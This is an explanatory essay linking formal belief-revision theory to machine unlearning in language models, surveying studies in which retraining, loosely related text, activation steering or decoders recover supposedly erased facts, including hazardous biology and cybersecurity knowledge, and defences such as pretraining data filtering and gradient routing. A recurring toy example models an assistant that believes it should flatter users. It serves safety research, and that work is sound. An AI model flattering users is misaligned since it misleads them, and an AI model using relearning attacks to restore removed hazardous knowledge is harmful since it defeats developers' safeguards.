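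Small steps have an advantage when some of the input is wrong. Schwind et al. (2026) observe that an agent that always accepts the latest input will have a false belief whenever that input is false, even after hundreds of correct ones. An agent that only raises the plausibility of each input can tolerate an occasional error, and it may settle on the truth if the inputs support the true situation more often than any other.

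### Repeated revision and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates

The AGM postulates put few constraints on how one revision affects the next. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for an agent that revises first by a and then by b. Here K stands for the agent's whole epistemic state, including its beliefs and its ordering of situations.

| Postulate | Condition | Requirement |
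|---|---|---|
| DP1 | b implies a | (K * a) * b gives the same beliefs as K * b |
| DP2 | b implies ¬a | (K * a) * b gives the same beliefs as K * b |
| DP3 | K * b contains a | (K * a) * b contains a |
| DP4 | K * b does not contain ¬a | (K * a) * b does not contain ¬a |

Under DP1, an agent that learns an animal is a bird, and then learns the more specific fact that it is a penguin, ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only the second fact. DP3 and DP4 prevent the first piece of information from counting against itself. If the agent would believe a after learning only b, it must also believe a after learning a and then b.

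Darwiche and Pearl proved that each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ordering. When an agent revises by a, DP1 keeps the order among the situations in which a is true, and DP2 keeps the order among those in which a is false. DP3 and DP4 compare a situation in which a is true with one in which it is false. If the first was more plausible, it must stay more plausible, and if the two were equally plausible, the first must not become less plausible than the second. Revision therefore shifts the a-situations up relative to the others and keeps the order within each group. The conditionalisation in the flattery example did the same for every n of at least 1. Lowering a belief violates the conditions for DP3 and DP4 because it shifts the groups in the opposite direction.

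The postulates do not determine how far the blocks should move. In lexicographic revision, every situation in which a is true becomes more plausible than every situation in which it is false. In the flattery example, any n above 2 produces this order. Full meet revision, which Rott calls amnesic, violates the postulates. When there is a conflict, it keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. It puts all the situations that the agent does not consider possible on one level, which discards the order that DP1 and DP2 protect.

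Researchers have long disputed DP2. Suppose a technician who knows nothing about a machine is told that its pump and its fan both work, and then that the pump is broken. The second message contradicts the first, so DP2 requires the technician to end up with the same beliefs as if only the second had arrived. The technician must therefore have no opinion about the fan, even though the second message didn't mention it.

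Repeated change also weakens the link that the Levi identity makes between contraction and revision. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that there are more iterated revision operators than iterated contraction operators, so contraction cannot generate every iterated revision operator. They take this as a sign that revision is the more basic operation.

### Contraction, marginalisation and conditionalisation as ways to forget

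Contraction removes a belief but leaves the agent able to consider whether it is true. Marginalisation removes a basic proposition from the agent's language, along with every opinion that depends on it. It merges situations that differ only in whether that proposition is true, and each merged situation takes the lowest rank among those it combines.

If the flattering agent marginalises out p, "p and q" merges with "q, not p" at rank 0, and the other two merge at rank 1. The agent can no longer represent whether users rate flattery higher, but it still believes as firmly as before that it should flatter them. If it marginalises out q instead, it still believes with firmness 2 that users rate flattery higher, but it can no longer represent the norm.

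Becker and colleagues give the example of a small knowledge base with four rules about penguins, birds and flight, including "penguins are birds" and "whatever flies is not a penguin". After the agent forgets "penguin", it knows only that whatever flies is a bird. This follows James Delgrande's general account of forgetting, in which the agent keeps exactly those consequences of its knowledge that it can express without the forgotten term. Such forgetting never adds knowledge, and forgetting several terms gives the same result whether the agent forgets them together or one after another.

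Delgrande does not count contraction as forgetting, whereas Becker and colleagues use the word more broadly. They extended Delgrande's axioms to ranking functions and showed that marginalisation is the most informative operation that satisfies the extended axioms. But when they rewrote the axioms for forgetting sentences rather than vocabulary, only trivial operations satisfied the new version. They conclude that removing a term from the language and contracting by a belief are essentially different.

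Conditionalisation counts as forgetting when the agent restricts its attention to the situations in which some sentence is true and drops the rest. Conditionalisation with a finite n is milder because the other situations stay in the ranking at higher numbers, and contrary input can return them to their earlier ranks, as in the flattery example. Marginalisation cannot be reversed this way. Once "p and q" and "q, not p" have merged, nothing in the agent's state records which was more plausible, so giving the agent back the term "p" would not restore its old opinion.

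In this picture, marginalisation is the closest formal counterpart to erasing, and conditionalisation with a finite n is the closest to reweighting, though this parallel, like the earlier ones, is only an illustration. Becker and colleagues note, in discussing the European right to be forgotten, that deleting a record is not enough if a system fitted to the data can still infer what the record contained.

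### Norms and preferences

Changes in norms, which Alchourrón and Makinson studied before AGM theory, raise problems of choice similar to those in belief change. If two rules conflict in a particular case, a judge has to set one aside. Sven Ove Hansson and Makinson compared this with choosing which sentences to remove in contraction. Unlike a removed sentence, the rule set aside stays in the legal code and applies again in the next case.

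Governatori and Rotolo's model must represent time explicitly because a legislature can remove a rule in different ways. It can repeal the rule from today onwards, which leaves its past effects in place, or annul it retroactively, which may undo them. A theory that records only whether the rule is in the code cannot distinguish repeal from annulment.

To model preferences, researchers replace ordinary sentences with sentences of the form "x ≥ y", meaning x is at least as good as y. An agent adopts a new preference by revising its set of these sentences, and it can give one up by partial meet contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that modeling preferences this way also seems to require some changes to the AGM model. One complication is that preferences constrain each other in ways that don't follow from classical logic. Suppose an assistant ranks flattering a user at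 least as high as staying silent, and staying silent at least as high as correcting the user. If preferences are transitive, it must also rank flattering at least as high as correcting. To give up this last preference, it has to give up at least one of the other two.

How firmly an agent holds a preference is also separate from how strong the preference is. An assistant might consider accuracy only slightly better than approval yet be very hard to talk out of that view, or consider it far better yet change its mind after one objection. Entrenchment and ranks measure how hard a belief, norm or preference is to give up, whereas reweighting changes how much it influences a language model's behaviour, and increasing that influence does not necessarily make it last.

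### How far the theory applies to language models

No one has found a place in a language model's weights that stores a rank for each belief. Researchers can try to measure firmness from the model's behavior by counting the contrary arguments or training examples needed to reverse an answer, and tests of belief depth work roughly this way. But the count may differ between arguments in a conversation and further training, whereas a ranking function uses a single number for both.

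It is hard to determine how confident a model is even in a single answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give the answer a probability of 80%, or it can always give the answer and add "I am 80% sure". Editing one does not necessarily change the other, and it is unclear which one a given model uses. The paper uses Bayesian probability as its standard because AGM theory covers only full belief.

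This is one of twelve problems that Hase and colleagues describe in treating model editing as belief revision. Several come from the theory itself. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, that fact doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Other problems concern whether a model has beliefs to revise. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different writers in different contexts, and an edit might affect its imitation of only some of them. Training a model to predict the next word also does little to encourage it to learn how to revise its beliefs, although other researchers have found that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

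Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, draws a direct formal link between training and belief change for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is turned into 0 or 1 by a threshold. Each combination of inputs represents a possible situation, and the network's "beliefs" are whatever is true in all the situations for which it outputs 1. Every weight update takes the network from one belief set to another. Aravanis proves that, under one condition, a single lexicographic revision operator and a single matching contraction operator can describe all of training, with one revision and one contraction for each update.

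In effect, the condition requires that the network's answer to each input change at most once during training. Aravanis reports two small examples that meet it. One network learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over four stages. Another learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and got 29 of its 30 training images right. Aravanis describes the pattern as common in practice but not guaranteed. The theorem does not cover the case that matters most for erasure, in which a network loses an answer through unlearning and regains it in later training, because that answer changes twice.

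The theorem also cannot predict what an update will do, because its proof derives the sentences for each revision and contraction from the network's behaviour before and after the update. The ordering of situations also comes from the proof, not from the weights. Since the belief sets record only inputs and outputs, two networks with the same behaviour have the same beliefs, even if one has lost some information and the other merely suppresses it. Aravanis also mentions a learning system, by Schwind and others, that uses improvement operators directly and sorts examples into two classes about as well as standard methods. This shows that belief change can serve as a learning method, but not that ordinary networks learn this way.

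Experiments on language models give more reason for doubt. Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on an artificial collection of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) about people and things. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where people had studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers fine-tuned the model on one new fact at a time and compared the result with what a rational agent should then believe, which they calculated using a Bayesian model fitted to the same data.

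After an edit, the model almost always got the edited sentence right, and its answers about other people barely changed. But when the new fact should have changed a second answer about the same person, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. For example, an edit to where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. It did not even come to accept the edited sentence with "is true" added at the end.

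Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model was too small to have some basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better. Still, their result shows that a model can learn a new answer without drawing its consequences. Emergent misalignment is the opposite failure, in which the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread too far. Researchers have to measure how far a correction spreads, because they can't predict it from the logical relations between sentences.

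In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested something closer to contraction, though only within a conversation, with the weights fixed. They told ten open models, most with 4 to 32 billion weights, to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because the score supported it independently, so in the terms of kernel contraction, the conclusion had two kernels and the withdrawal broke only one.

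The models had all answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 46.7% when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% when it should have changed. In the first case, accuracy ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-14B to 91.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the average to 74.5%. In some of this reasoning, the model left the former priority candidate out of the comparison because it treated the loss of priority as a disqualification. This confuses removing a belief with accepting its negation.

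The models showed the same weakness on two sets of logic problems, but on questions about simple stories they did slightly worse when the answer should have changed. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in the five models that Park and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the set of problems. Models fine-tuned only on the candidate task improved by just 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three sets, so most of what they had learned may have been specific to choosing candidates.

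## How unlearning works and what relearning brings back

Unlearning changes a model's weights through further training on a forget set (examples of what to remove) and usually a retain set (examples of what to keep). Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set.

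### Four ways of training a model to forget

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts. With α at 0, this is plain gradient ascent. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the first term keeps rewarding the model for making forget-set text less likely long after it has stopped producing that text. Unless something holds it back, this can ruin the whole model, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. The loss also depends only on probabilities. A model can reach a low probability by losing a fact or by learning not to state it, and the loss is the same either way.

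*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss meant to prevent the collapse. It adapts a kind of preference training in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the better answer and treats every forget-set text as a worse one. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss is the average over the forget set of

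(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to the lower bound that this loss has for any finite β. As β approaches 0, according to *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Differentiating the loss shows why. Each step lowers the answer's probability as gradient ascent would, but the update is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely, so the updates almost stop. With β = 0.1, the factor is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore does less damage than gradient ascent, but it too acts only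 on the probability of an answer.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed working on the activations instead. Its method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), starts from a random direction u and a size c. On forget-set text, it trains the model to move the activations h at a chosen layer towards c·u, by lowering the squared distance ‖h − c·u‖² for every token. On retain-set text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that RMU takes little compute because it disturbs only a short run of layers and updates very few weights. When a forget-set topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise, but most of the network's weights, and whatever they store, are unchanged.

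Unlearning can have a very narrow effect. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forget-set subjects fell from 89% to 2%, but its accuracy on text questions that named the same subjects fell only from 86% to 84%. The model still knew about the subjects but no longer connected that knowledge with the pictures.

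A developer can also train the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger turn each wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and train the model on all of these statements. If the training works perfectly, the model spreads its probability over the wrong options and avoids the right one. Anyone who could see those probabilities could work out the right answer.

### Removal as zero mutual information

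A model can therefore answer every question wrongly and still contain the answers. Deeb and Roger define information as removed when the final weights no longer depend on it. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948. If unlearning has removed that information, the same training and unlearning in a world where the year was 1949 should produce weights that don't differ in any predictable way. The weights may still differ by chance, because training involves randomness.

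In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. U fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, the uncertainty is one bit. If someone with the weights could find the right answer nine times out of ten, the weights would contain at least about half a bit of information about it. The information has been removed only if someone with the weights can do no better than chance.

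The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess. Even after unlearning the organisation's founding date, a model could use general knowledge to rule out that it is a million years old. The definition is also hard to meet, because all four methods use the forget set, including its answers, to decide how to change the weights, so they can leave a trace of an answer even if the model never gives it.

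### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because that would require repeating its training many times with different answers. Deeb and Roger estimated it in 2024. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on T alone and measured its accuracy on V. T carries almost no information about V, so high accuracy on V means unlearning had left the answers in the weights.

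They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They tested three kinds of facts from pretraining: the years, questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic and professional knowledge), and a trimmed version of Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by making the model forget the facts in only one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

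Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level. Deeb and Roger summarise this with the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% under every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already gives a score of 25%. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which restores roughly four-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

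Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T still brought back high accuracy on the years in V. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent the open model Yi-6B a hundred unlearning requests in a row. Gradient ascent in small steps cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning returned it to 80.0%. With steps six times larger, accuracy fell to 0 and relearning raised it only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the retain set also stayed at 1.8%, so the unlearning had broken the model. In the other runs where forgetting lasted, the model also lost some of what it was supposed to keep. Some of the relearning in this study used the forget set itself, so part of the recovery may have been new learning, a possibility the T and V design rules out.

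The main result has held up on a newer model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the T and V test on Llama-3.1-8B. These are their results for RMU, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Forget set | Before unlearning | After RMU | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
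| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |

Biology came back least, but RMU also did the most general damage there, lowering the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

Low accuracy on V after retraining would not prove that the information was gone. To see how much the test can detect, Deeb and Roger built a model certain to contain hidden facts. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays never changed. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might still defeat the test. The test also doesn't suit capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide them into parts so that learning one doesn't help the model learn the others.

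### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. They made up names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then made it unlearn them. After RMU, retraining on T brought most of V back. After gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35%, not far above guessing. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and it scored at most 31.2% on V, which confirms that T teaches almost nothing about V.

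Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. But they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and a small flaw in an earlier version of it changed the result. In that version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods.

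Chew and colleagues found a similar contrast in how fast models forget. In two models that take images, they compared real faces and landmarks, known from pretraining, with invented people and landmarks learned by fine-tuning. Under NPO, accuracy on the invented subjects dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

They also offer a mathematical reason. If a model learned a fact by fine-tuning, there is an earlier version of the model without that fact, and undoing the fine-tuning returns to it at no cost to what that version knew. A fact from pretraining has no such version to return to. Suppose a developer needs to lower the model's score on the target knowledge by γ. Under their assumptions, its score on other knowledge then falls by at least

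μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

K limits how fast the target score can change as the weights move. μ measures how much moving the weights harms other knowledge, and ε₀ measures how much a small movement could still improve it. If ε₀ is small enough, the loss is always above zero, and it grows roughly with the square of γ. The proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction carries a penalty for other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The proof formalizes the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other knowledge, but it doesn't show that real models behave this way.

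Many benchmarks train a model on invented facts just before trying to remove them, which may make unlearning look easier than it is. Chew and colleagues found that models often forgot the examples used for unlearning more thoroughly than new pictures of the same subjects. They also found that comparisons between methods depended on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). At one rate, RMU clearly outperformed a variant of gradient ascent that penalises drift from the original model on retained data. At a rate five times higher, the variant did much better than RMU.

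When nine methods were tuned separately, gradient difference ranked first on one model and second on the other, ahead of several newer methods. On the first model, it also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained pictures from 72% to 48%. These scores measure what a model answers, so a high rank doesn't mean the knowledge has left the weights.

### Relearning from loosely related text

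Retraining on harmless text that doesn't contain the answers can also bring back forgotten facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect, called benign relearning, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a question-and-answer benchmark. They then picked one book by each of the ten and retrained the model on text that never mentioned it. The model began to produce the missing titles again. In a similar test, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books recovered the name Hermione Granger after retraining on excerpts that left her out. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

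Hu and colleagues also tried relearning with general paragraphs based on public articles about topics in WMDP. A second language model graded the answers to 70 questions, giving higher grades to more relevant answers. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient difference lowered the average to 1.09, and relearning raised it to 5.2. NPO lowered it to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08. The paragraphs contained no direct answers, but they covered the same subjects as the questions and might have helped a model work some answers out. This result is therefore weaker evidence of hidden memory than the T and V test.

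Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure does more than a related topic to restore what a model has unlearned. In an earlier benchmark, texts closer in topic to the unlearned material restored more of it. But the texts differed in length, so some gave the model more training steps than others. The benchmark also measured recovery at a single point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and compared the highest scores, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even dummy Latin text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

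They then tested whether the topic or the structure of the retraining data matters more. The model was trained to forget ten TOFU authors, and the test was whether it could give their full names again after retraining. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, and these could include the name. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in wording close to the test's. The second set restored more under all three unlearning methods they tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while the similarly worded questions restored the names after a few updates.

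Yoon and colleagues attribute this to which words unlearning suppresses. Answers in TOFU often begin with a fixed phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Because the phrase recurs throughout the forget set, unlearning suppresses it much more than the names. Retraining on sentences of the same form restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name. To test this, they varied the wording of the forget-set questions before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed the phrase and the name about equally, and after 50 steps of it, the same retraining recovered nothing. This supports their explanation, at least for a benchmark with unusually uniform questions.

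It is harder to reconcile with the results on invented birthdays. Those facts also shared one format, yet after unlearning with gradient difference, retraining on T recovered little of V. Deeb and Roger had unlearned several rewordings of each fact, which may have had a similar effect to Yoon and colleagues' rewording, but this is a guess.

### Why brief training restores so much

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. When a model processes the forget set, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. They ranked the directions by variance and measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each one. Most of the movement was along the top few. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of it there, and much less along the minor directions. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction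 k that relearning reverses:

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · n)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The top directions capture what the forget-set texts have in common, so training on any similar text moves the model back along them. This would explain why training on facts in T can restore unrelated facts in V. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' results, since sentence form is one of the things the texts share.

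As a further check, Xiao and colleagues compared keeping unlearning away from the top directions with keeping it away from the same number of middle-ranking or random ones. After retraining, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when unlearning avoided the top directions and about 37% when it avoided either of the other sets. The difference is modest, but they had predicted that avoiding the top directions would lead to lower accuracy.

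Information can also stay in the activations without reaching the output. In its last step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same result as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, information encoded along that direction can't affect the model's answer.

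Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's activations can contain information about a sensitive answer that does not reach its output. Let ε measure how unequally a direction in the activations affects the output scores. The information that reaches the output through this direction is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along it, while the information in the activations has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. When ε is 0, none of this information reaches the output, however much the activations contain. The theorem does not show that unlearning methods make this happen.

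To test whether unlearned models still hold the information they were meant to forget, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder on each layer of several such models. Each decoder learned to produce answers from its layer's activations on 80% of the forget set and was tested on the other 20%. For one question whose answer was 2005, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on one of its later layers answered 2005. Decoders recovered substantial information across three benchmarks. RMU had done well against simpler probes that only choose among listed options, but it leaked more than NPO when the decoder could write freely about hazardous biology.

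These results don't separate memory from new learning as cleanly as the T and V test. In TOFU, the held-out questions can be about the same authors as the training questions, so a decoder might learn some answers from its own training. The relearning test in the same paper can also mix the two. On a set of news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for reciting the text. NPO cut this to 0.3, and relearning on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. After unlearning with gradient difference, relearning raised the score to 73.2, above the original model's score, so some of that increase must have been new learning.

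Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, restored forgotten facts without retraining. They translated TOFU into four more languages, fine-tuned models on it and then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about a few authors. This mostly changed the later layers, while the early and middle layers responded to questions much as before. They then took the model from before unlearning, made it forget a different group of authors and recorded how its activations changed. When they subtracted that change from the activations of the first unlearned model, about 50% of the lost knowledge returned in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Subtracting random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect.

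Because the direction came from authors other than the forgotten ones, much of the unlearning must have been a general suppression shared by both groups. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention using the forgotten facts themselves, so the percentages are upper estimates. They also needed the model from before unlearning, so the experiment is more a way to study unlearning than a practical attack. TOFU facts also come from fine-tuning, so the easier removal that Deeb and Roger saw with birthdays doesn't hold for every fine-tuned fact and every method.

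### A parallel with contraction by "t or v"

In the T and V experiment, putting back some of the lost facts brings back others. This resembles the Recovery postulate of AGM theory, under which adding back a removed belief restores everything lost with it, though the parallel is only an illustration.

Let t be a fact from T and v an unrelated fact from V, and let K be a belief set that contains both. K then also contains "t or v". Suppose the agent contracts by "t or v". Each of the two facts implies "t or v" by itself, so the agent has to give up both. Now it learns t again. Since t implies "t or v", adding t gives the agent at least everything that adding "t or v" would:

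K ⊆ (K ÷ (t ∨ v)) + (t ∨ v) ⊆ (K ÷ (t ∨ v)) + t

In the first step, Recovery, the agent gets back all of K, including v, without being told v again. As in the Cleopatra case, the contraction keeps a conditional, here "if t or v, then v", which is equivalent to "if t then v", so the agent infers v when it relearns t. The same happens with more than two facts: after contracting by "at least one of these is true", relearning any one of them restores the rest.

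A belief base that contains only t and v behaves differently. Each fact is by itself a kernel for "t or v", so the agent has to cut both. Adding t back restores t and its consequences but not v, because the base never listed "if t then v" as a separate item.

Contracting by "t or v" is only one way to model the experiment. An agent could stop believing t and stop believing v but still believe that at least one of them is true. If it contracts by t and then by v, Recovery does not guarantee that relearning t will bring v back. That happens only if "if t then v" survives the second contraction, which depends on the agent's entrenchment ordering.

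If the belief-set version describes what happens in a network, experiments should find something in the unlearned weights that functions as "if t then v". Disabling it should keep v from returning while the model relearns t. Retraining on false versions of the facts in T, or on unrelated text in the same format, should not restore V, because neither implies "t or v". Relearning a single fact from T should restore about as much of V as relearning hundreds.

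Most of the evidence so far points the other way. Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten names using questions about authors the model had never forgotten, and Xiang and colleagues did it without teaching the model anything. Both results fit a simpler account, in which the facts stayed in the weights and unlearning added a shared tendency not to state facts of that kind, which retraining or steering can weaken. In AGM terms, the agent on this account kept its beliefs and only stopped expressing them.

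The belief-base version predicts that retraining on T leaves accuracy on V no higher than in a model that never learned V. Results on the birthdays come close to this after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. But a network in which each birthday was still stored but suppressed separately could give the same result, because relearning one birthday would not restore the others. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that other methods of recovering V, such as decoders trained on the activations, also do no better on the unlearned model than on one that never saw the birthdays.

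## Methods that make erasure harder to reverse, and their costs

Brief retraining can undo most unlearning because most of the unwanted content stays in the weights. Some researchers therefore keep the content out of the weights during pretraining, or confine it to weights they can delete. Others change the finished model more thoroughly than ordinary unlearning does. Every method takes extra computing power, reduces the model's general ability or requires labelling data. The relearning attacks used to test these methods vary greatly in strength, so the results are seldom directly comparable.

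### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents in the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then identify harmless documents to keep, but for most of the training text the researchers skipped this check and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

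The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions in which a model can't compare the answer options. They still showed substantial resistance after being fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

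This attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run it can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

Filtering gives no protection when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. A developer that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of hazardous knowledge.

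The team also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful text, but the model would also learn from more hazardous documents.

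### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing trains a model on all the data while controlling which parts of the network learn from each example. Normally, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks or rescales parts of that gradient depending on what the example is about.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues tried this in *Gradient Routing* (2024), using a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons to some layers. For selected words in the forget stories, they slowed or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the retain set to repair the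 damage. They then tested for relearning by retraining the model on 64 forget stories.

Filtering the data and training from scratch resisted relearning best when every forget story had a label. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, before and after the retraining. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help the model predict unlabelled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so they cause less learning about forests elsewhere in the network.

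Performance on the retained stories worsened in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. The results were also sensitive to the choice of words, neurons and learning rates.

In a model with 700 million weights, the team routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to chosen neurons. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model on general text and retrained it on two hazardous-biology documents. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous-biology text, and 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 routed items from the calculation barely changed the 0.18 increase, so the deleted neurons had held more than those items.

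Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the unwanted knowledge. It treats each training example in one of three ways:

- If the label marks the example as unwanted, the model uses all its weights to process it, but only the reserved weights change.
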